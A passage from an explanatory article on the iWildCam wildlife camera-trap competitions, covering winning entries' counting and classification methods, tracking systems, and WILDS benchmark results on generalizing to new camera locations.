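The winners had an error of 0.02933 on the half of the test set that decided the final ranking. This was 16% lower than the 0.03482 of the organizers' baseline, which combined Megvii's species predictions with the largest number of boxes in any frame, and 24% lower than the 0.03851 of a submission of all zeros. Only six teams beat the baseline, and the eighth-place team, at 0.03840, barely improved on all zeros.

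Cunha and colleagues also report how the score changed as they altered parts of the system:

| Mirrored copies | Combining the frames | Minimum confidence of a box | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Majority vote | 0.9 | 0.03149 |
| Yes | Majority vote | 0.9 | 0.03060 |
| Yes | Average | 0.9 | 0.02949 |
| Yes | Average | 0.8 | 0.02933 |

Averaging the classifier's scores across the frames of a burst helped most. For example, a classifier might give "hyena" 0.50 and "jackal" 0.40 in each of two blurred frames, then "hyena" 0.03 and "jackal" 0.95 in a clear one. A majority vote returns "hyena" by two frames to one. Averaging returns "jackal", 0.58 to 0.34, because the large margin in the clear frame outweighs the small margins in the blurred ones.

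The first two changes, which affect only how species are identified, together lowered the error about thirteen times as much as changing the box threshold, the only change that affects the count. The experiments don't show how much the counting rule or Balanced Group Softmax contributed, because none of them used a different rule or left out Balanced Group Softmax. With a threshold of 0.9, though, the winners would have finished behind the second-place entry, which scored 0.02938. They had used 0.9 earlier, but found that it discarded too many good boxes and moved to 0.8, the value in the organizers' baseline.

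MaxBoxCount can report only one species per sequence. It also undercounts whenever animals enter and leave the frame during a sequence, as with the baboons, even if the detector makes no mistakes. The team thought it more natural to track each animal from frame to frame, classify each track and count the tracks. They tried this during the competition with DeepSORT, an established tracker, and with features from networks trained to recognize individuals, but ran out of time.

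### An entry that used place, season and motion

A 2021 entry from CONABIO, Mexico's national biodiversity commission, followed the same counting rule but used much more of the available information. Its author added iNaturalist photographs to the training set, brightened the night images and trained three networks of different sizes on crops.

One was a geographic prior, a small model that estimates how likely each species is at a given place and time of year. The entry multiplied the classifier's output by this estimate. Suppose a classifier gives one species 0.45 and a similar one 0.40, and the prior gives them 0.1 and 0.8. The products are 0.045 and 0.32, so the second species now scores higher. Coordinates may be easier to use this way than satellite patches because nearby cameras have similar coordinates, so a model can apply what it learned at one camera to a new one in the same region.

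The other step checked for motion. MegaDetector's false boxes often sit on a rock or a stump, which doesn't move during the burst. The entry compared the frames and dropped any box with a confidence below 0.9 in which nothing had moved. Otherwise, a persistent false box would add an animal to the total in every frame. However, this step may also remove a resting animal from the count if its box has a confidence below 0.9.

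No published experiment isolates the effect of the prior or the motion check. The entry's author found that adding whole-image networks, with a weight of 0.3 against 0.7 for the crop networks, beat every earlier version. This result came after the deadline and did not count toward the ranking, but it agrees with the experience of the 2020 entrants and with the winners' design.

### Tracking, five years later

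The Amazonas team later returned to tracking. *PuTR-CouT* (Cunha, Colonna and dos Santos, 2026) describes a system that starts with MegaDetector's boxes and uses a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict which boxes in successive frames show the same animal. A matching algorithm then links the boxes into tracks. The system classifies each track separately, so it can count more than one species in a sequence, such as three zebras and two wildebeest.

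Such a network has to learn from examples of tracked animals, and the iWildCam data has none, so the team made artificial ones. They took sequences in which the detector found at most one box per frame and assumed that the boxes in each sequence showed the same animal. They then merged several such sequences from the same camera location and part of the day, so that background and light would match. In the resulting groups, they knew which box belonged to which animal. The network works on cropped boxes, so the team did not have to assemble whole pictures. To decide how many animals to put in each group, they fitted a statistical distribution to MaxBoxCount's counts on the training set. They generated 75,000 sequences, slightly fewer than half of which contained animals.

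Both shortcuts could train the tracker to undercount. If two deer walk past one after the other, each alone in its frame, they count as one deer in the training data. Group sizes copied from MaxBoxCount will be too small wherever MaxBoxCount misses animals. The team acknowledges that the single-animal assumption sometimes fails and accepts the resulting noise.

They also had to remove parts of the original tracker that suit ordinary video. For instance, it accepted a track only after three sightings, but a camera trap may capture an animal in only one frame.

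For comparison, they updated MaxBoxCount with a newer version of MegaDetector and stronger classifiers but kept its counting rule. This version achieved the best score yet reported on the 2021 test, and the tracker scored slightly lower. The tracker's advantages are that it can handle several species and that a person can check each track. Handling several species adds little to the score if mixed groups are rare. In Snapshot Serengeti, the large African collection, 95% of the sequences with animals contain a single species.

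### Counting alone in 2022, and the end of the series

In 2022 the organizers dropped species recognition. They wrote in iWildCam (2022) that asking for species and counts together had taught them how difficult it was to solve two hard tasks at once and to interpret the results. The 2021 scores were indeed hard to interpret, because a low score could reflect good counting, good classification or caution. Counting animals without identifying them removes the double penalty for naming the wrong species, but an entry no longer provides everything an ecologist needs to estimate a species' abundance.

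The competition ran from 21 March to 30 May 2022. iWildCam was one of eight challenges at that year's workshop, FGVC9, held on 19 June. The workshop's eleven organizers included Beery, Cole, Mac Aodha and Van Horn, who had all organized earlier editions, according to FGVC9's *The 9th Workshop on Fine-Grained Visual Categorization Call for Papers* (2022).

Two related methods, FilterDetector and DLEDetector, ranked first and third. Both try to improve MegaDetector's boxes. FilterDetector applies several filters and combines the resulting sets of boxes into one, while DLEDetector uses two further neural networks to correct MegaDetector's detections. Both did better than the best 2021 method and a plain MegaDetector baseline, with reported gains of 9.09% and 6.44%. These gains show that cleaner boxes help, but they don't measure how many animals the methods still missed.

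Even with counting as the only task, the leading teams did not switch to tracking. Cunha and colleagues note that the top 2022 entries still relied on heuristics much like using the highest count from any single frame. That rule can be hard to beat because it is correct whenever all the animals appear together in one frame, as is always true when a sequence contains only one animal. A better method would help on sequences where some animals leave the view as others enter.

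In 2021 the organizers planned to add tasks in later years, such as outlining animals or estimating their distance from the camera, but the series ended before they did. FGVC10's *Competitions* lists contests for 2023 on deep-sea creatures, fungi, snakes and the links between images and language. *Computer Vision Competitions on Natural-World datasets* (2023) mentions another, on predicting where species occur, but neither page includes a camera-trap contest. The FGVC workshop's 2024 list has no iWildCam either. The 2025 contests included one on recognizing individual animals of several species, the skill that mark-recapture requires, but none on counting animals in camera-trap bursts. The workshop continued, and LifeCLEF (2026) ran a competition as part of the workshop's thirteenth edition in Denver.

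## What later research found with the 2020 data

The iWildCam competitions ranked models by how well they did at new camera locations, but did not measure how much worse each model did there than at the locations it was trained on. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), which Beery co-wrote, measured this drop. It is a collection of ten datasets whose training and test data differ in ways that occur in practice. They include tissue images from different hospitals, product reviews by different customers and the 2020 iWildCam photographs.

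### How WILDS divides the photographs

The WILDS version has 203,029 images from 323 camera locations and 182 labels, one of which is "empty". Koh and colleagues assigned the locations at random:

| Part of the data | Locations | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 243 | 129,809 |
| Validation at seen locations | among the 243 | 7,314 |
| Test at seen locations | among the 243 | 8,154 |
| Validation at new locations | 32 | 14,961 |
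| Test at new locations | 48 | 42,791 |

The validation and test images from seen locations come from different days than the training images.

The 2020 competition had 441 training locations, but WILDS has 323 in total. Koh and colleagues used only the Kaggle training data, because the organizers wanted to keep the hidden test set for a later competition. They also applied the clean-up that the organizers made for 2021. This clean-up almost certainly explains the lower count, because the 2021 training set also has 323 locations and only 285 more images than WILDS. Koh and colleagues do not mention the 441 locations.

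Koh and colleagues added the test at seen locations because a low score at new ones may mean that the model failed to generalize or that the photographs are hard to classify. The cleanest check would be to train a second model partly on photographs from the test cameras and compare both models on the same images. They left that to later work and instead compared scores at seen and new locations, reasoning that the two groups should be about equally difficult because so many cameras were assigned at random.

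The WILDS models also classified single images instead of sequences, and they did not crop images with MegaDetector, whose training data is not public and so cannot be controlled in an experiment. Using sequences and cropping had both helped competition entries, so WILDS scores understate what a complete camera-trap system can do.

### Ordinary training and three alternatives

The baseline was a ResNet-50 network pretrained on ImageNet. Ordinary training reduces the average loss over all training images and ignores which camera took them. Koh and colleagues compared it with three methods that use this information:

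- CORAL penalizes the network when the averages and correlations of its internal features differ between cameras.
- IRM, or invariant risk minimization, looks for features on which the same final classifier works best for every camera.
- Group DRO, a form of distributionally robust optimization, reduces the loss on whichever camera currently has the highest loss.

The table gives macro F1 on a scale from 0 to 100, as WILDS does, so 31.0 means 0.31.

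| Method | Accuracy, seen | Accuracy, new | Macro F1, seen | Macro F1, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.7% | 71.6% | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| CORAL | 73.7% | 73.3% | 43.5 | 32.8 |
| IRM | 59.9% | 59.8% | 22.4 | 15.1 |
| Group DRO | 71.6% | 72.7% | 37.5 | 23.9 |

With ordinary training, accuracy fell by only 4 points at new locations, while macro F1 fell by 16. This suggests that rare species suffered most. Accuracy is a shaky guide here, though, because it depends on how many empty frames a camera happens to take. The same model was right 62.7% of the time at the 32 validation locations and 71.6% at the 48 test locations, all of them new to it. (The macro F1 of 0.62 reported for the 2020 competition's baseline is not comparable with any of these scores.)

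Only CORAL beat ordinary training on macro F1 at new locations, by 1.8 points. It narrowed the gap between seen and new locations from 16.0 points to 10.7, but about two thirds of that reduction came from doing worse at seen locations. IRM had the smallest gap, 7.3 points, but was by far the worst model because it scored low at both seen and new locations.

Koh and colleagues suspect that IRM did so badly because the usual estimate of its penalty is inaccurate when some cameras have few images. IRM also trailed ordinary training in *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026), with a macro F1 of 6.2 against 11.2. Ordinary training scored far below the WILDS baseline in that paper, so the two sets of results cannot be combined.

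### Images from 3,215 more cameras

Labeling photographs is expensive, and most conservation groups have plenty of unlabeled ones. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021), which Beery also co-authored, added 819,120 unlabeled images from 3,215 Wildlife Conservation Society cameras that do not appear in the labeled data.

The researchers tried three ways of using the unlabeled images. CORAL and DANN train the network to produce similar features for labeled and unlabeled images. In self-training (Pseudo-Label, FixMatch and Noisy Student), a network labels the unlabeled images and then trains on those labels. SwAV pretrains a network by grouping similar unlabeled images, before any training with labels.

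| Training | Macro F1, seen | Macro F1, new |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled images only | 47.0 | 32.2 |
| Noisy Student | 47.5 | 32.1 |
| DANN | 48.5 | 31.9 |
| FixMatch | 46.3 | 31.0 |
| Pseudo-Label | 47.3 | 30.3 |
| SwAV | 47.3 | 29.0 |
| CORAL | 40.5 | 27.9 |
| True labels for the extra images | 54.6 | 44.0 |

No method that used the extra images without their labels did better than ignoring the images. The images did contain useful information, because when Sagawa and colleagues added the true labels, ordinary training improved by 11.8 points at new locations and 7.6 at locations seen in training (last row).

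*Recognition in Terra Incognita* predicted that the gap would narrow with many more than ten training locations but could not test this. In this experiment, the gap shrank from 14.8 points to 10.6 when thousands of labeled cameras were added to the original 243. The number of images also grew, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from having more cameras and how much from having more images.

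Unlabeled images may be more useful when they come from the cameras the model will be used on. WILDS has no such images for iWildCam, but it has them for some other datasets. On the tissue images, SwAV raised accuracy at a new hospital from 82.0% to 91.4% with unlabeled images from that hospital. *Chaos Is a LADDER* reports weaker evidence for camera traps. The best of the existing methods it lists, ARM-CML, adjusts its predictions to a batch of unlabeled images and reached a macro F1 of 14.7, against 11.2 for ordinary training.

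### Larger pretrained models

The largest gains since 2021 have come from starting with better pretrained models. One is CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text from the internet. CLIP can classify a photograph without further training by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of an ocelot" and choosing the closest. This works badly on the iWildCam data, where one of the smaller versions had a macro F1 of 8.7 at seen locations and 11.0 at new ones. Since this model had not trained on either group, its slightly higher score at the new locations gives some support to the assumption that they are no harder in themselves.

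Fine-tuning, or further training on the labeled camera-trap photographs, raises the scores a great deal. The usual method adds a new classifier on top of CLIP's image network and trains both. Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Finetune like you pretrain*, kept CLIP's original training task instead. Their method, FLYP, turns each label into a phrase and trains the network to place each photograph close to its own phrase and far from those of other photographs. They then averaged the fine-tuned model's weights with the original CLIP's.

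The table compares FLYP with earlier results. Model Soups averages the weights of more than 70 fine-tuned models, and ViT-L is a large vision transformer.

| Model | Macro F1, seen | Macro F1, new | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| PNASNet, ordinary training | 52.8 | 38.5 | 14.3 |
| ViT-L, ordinary training | 55.8 | 41.4 | 14.4 |
| ViT-L, Model Soups | 57.6 | 43.3 | 14.3 |
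| ViT-L, FLYP | 59.9 | 46.0 | 13.9 |

From the first row to the last, scores rose by 12.9 points at seen locations and 15.0 at new ones, so the gap narrowed by only 2.1 points. That narrowing is uncertain because scores vary by about a point from one training run to the next. The gap shrank more clearly as a share of the score at seen locations, from 34% to 23%.

Other work had found the same pattern. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports a strong correlation between performance on familiar and on shifted data across many tests, including iWildCam. Its iWildCam tests covered ten network designs, with and without ImageNet pretraining. *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023) also fitted linear trends to the two iWildCam scores, for networks pretrained on different collections. If models fall on such a line, a higher score at new locations mostly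 reflects a better model overall. A method that specifically improved robustness would lift models above the line.

Recent fine-tuning methods have not clearly done so. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) observe in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* that fine-tuning overwrites much of what CLIP has learned. Their method, SAE-FT, breaks CLIP's internal representation of an image into separate features, such as "ladder" or "red paint" for a fire truck. During fine-tuning, it penalizes features that CLIP did not already use for that image, so the network mostly changes how much weight it gives each existing feature.

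On the smaller CLIP model, SAE-FT scored 49.6 at seen locations and 38.1 at new ones, the best new-location score in the paper's comparison. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 47.2 and 35.6, so the gap between seen and new locations was nearly the same, at 11.6 points compared with 11.5 for SAE-FT. The second-best method, StarFT, scored 37.1 at new locations. SAE-FT's runs had a standard deviation of 1.6, so its lead over StarFT could easily be due to chance. FLYP had already reached a higher new-location score, 46.0, with a larger model in 2022.

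### Criticisms of the benchmark

A lead of one point means little on this test because macro F1 is very sensitive to rare species. If a species has only one test image, a model scores 100 on that species if it labels the image correctly and gives no other image the same label, and 0 if it misses the image. The average covers at most 182 classes, so that one image changes the overall score by at least 0.55 points, and two such images would be enough to close the gap between StarFT and SAE-FT.

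The choice of cameras affects the score even more. The original baseline had a macro F1 of 37.4 at the 32 new validation locations and 31.0 at the 48 new test locations. Koh and colleagues point out that the two groups contain different species, and macro F1 averages only over the species present. They defend the measure because rare and endangered species are the most important ones to monitor. They repeat each experiment with different random starting points, which shows how much results vary between training runs but not how much they depend on those 48 cameras.

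Researchers save versions of a network during training and keep the one that does best on validation data. In *Improving Baselines in the Wild* (2021), Irie, Schlag and colleagues kept one version for its validation accuracy and another for its validation macro F1. The version chosen for accuracy was more accurate at the new validation locations, 66.6% to 64.1%, but slightly less accurate at the test locations, 68.6% to 69.0%. Validation results are thus a weak guide to test results on this dataset. Koh and colleagues had reported that validation at new locations chose models at least as well as validation at locations seen in training. Both findings can be true, because validation at new locations can match or beat the alternative and still predict test results poorly.

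Irie and colleagues also counted the labels at each camera. Half of the cameras have fewer than five of the 182 labels, and none has more than 24. Switching cameras therefore changes the mix of animals as well as the background, and the drop between the two WILDS scores could be due to either or both.

This may also partly explain why CORAL and similar methods help so little. If one camera photographs mostly impalas and another mostly ocelots, a penalty on differences between the cameras also pushes the network to represent impalas and ocelots alike. Irie and colleagues raise the connection but say that it needs further analysis. The WILDS side answers that real cameras do differ in their animals, and that a benchmark that changed only the background would be cleaner but less like the problem ecologists have. That is a fair defense of WILDS as a test of whole systems, but it does not make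 WILDS a good way to find causes.

The third worry is that researchers have used the same 48 test locations since 2020. WILDS took its test images from Kaggle's training data, so their labels are public, unlike those of the Kaggle test. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn that tests of this general kind can leak information through pretraining on ImageNet and through choosing models with the help of test data. Careful authors avoid the second leak, as Goyal and colleagues did by choosing their settings only on validation images from seen locations. But a field can still overfit to a test if researchers mainly publish and copy the methods that happen to do well on it. This selection could plausibly produce a lead of a point or two, but it is a much less likely explanation for the 15 points gained between the first baseline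 and FLYP.

### Current classifiers in new places

All the WILDS cameras come from one worldwide pool, so a model is usually tested on new cameras in familiar kinds of places. A new region is harder, as the Idaho competition had shown. *WildIng* (2026) measured this with CLIP and a small trainable add-on called an adapter. In the region that supplied its training images, the adapted model was 84.8% accurate. On two test sets from another region, its accuracy fell to 27.5% and 16.2%, while plain CLIP, with no camera-trap training, reached 39.1% and 34.7%. Training on one region thus lowered CLIP's accuracy in another, whereas fine-tuning on the WILDS photographs had more than tripled its score at new cameras.

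Systems built for a single region can score much higher. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) presents DeepFaune-SSA, which crops animals with MegaDetector and then identifies the species. On outside datasets it reached an accuracy of 90.1% and a macro F1 of 0.902, with little difference between desert, savanna and woodland. The classifier scored 0.991 on held-out crops from its own data, but that figure excludes the detector's mistakes, so the drop to 0.902 doesn't measure how much moving to new places lowered performance. The 0.902 also can't be compared with FLYP's 0.46, because the species, the photographs and the use of a detector all differ.

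An average over many cameras also hides how much they differ. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a CLIP-style model trained on biological images, at 546 cameras from 17 collections. They gave it cropped images and a list of the species to expect at each camera, but did not train it on images from that camera. Its accuracy, averaged over species, was above 90% at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% at 162 others. They write that it is still an open question how to tell in advance which kind of camera one has.

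Jeon and colleagues also object to how iWildCam and WILDS frame the problem. An ecologist usually leaves a camera in one place for months or years and needs a model that keeps working there as the seasons and the animals change. The WILDS test at seen locations does not measure this, because it draws its days at random from the same period as the training days, so a model may be tested on a day that falls between two it trained on.

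Jeon and colleagues therefore trained on each camera's past and tested on the period that followed. In a comparison of 20 cameras, BioCLIP 2 averaged 75.8% without local training. Ordinary fine-tuning on all earlier photographs from the same camera lowered the average to 53.2%. The researchers attribute the drop to scarce, imbalanced training data, in which some species had not yet appeared, and to changes in the scene and the animals between periods. Updating only a small part of the network, with a loss that gives rare species more weight, raised the average to 82.2%.
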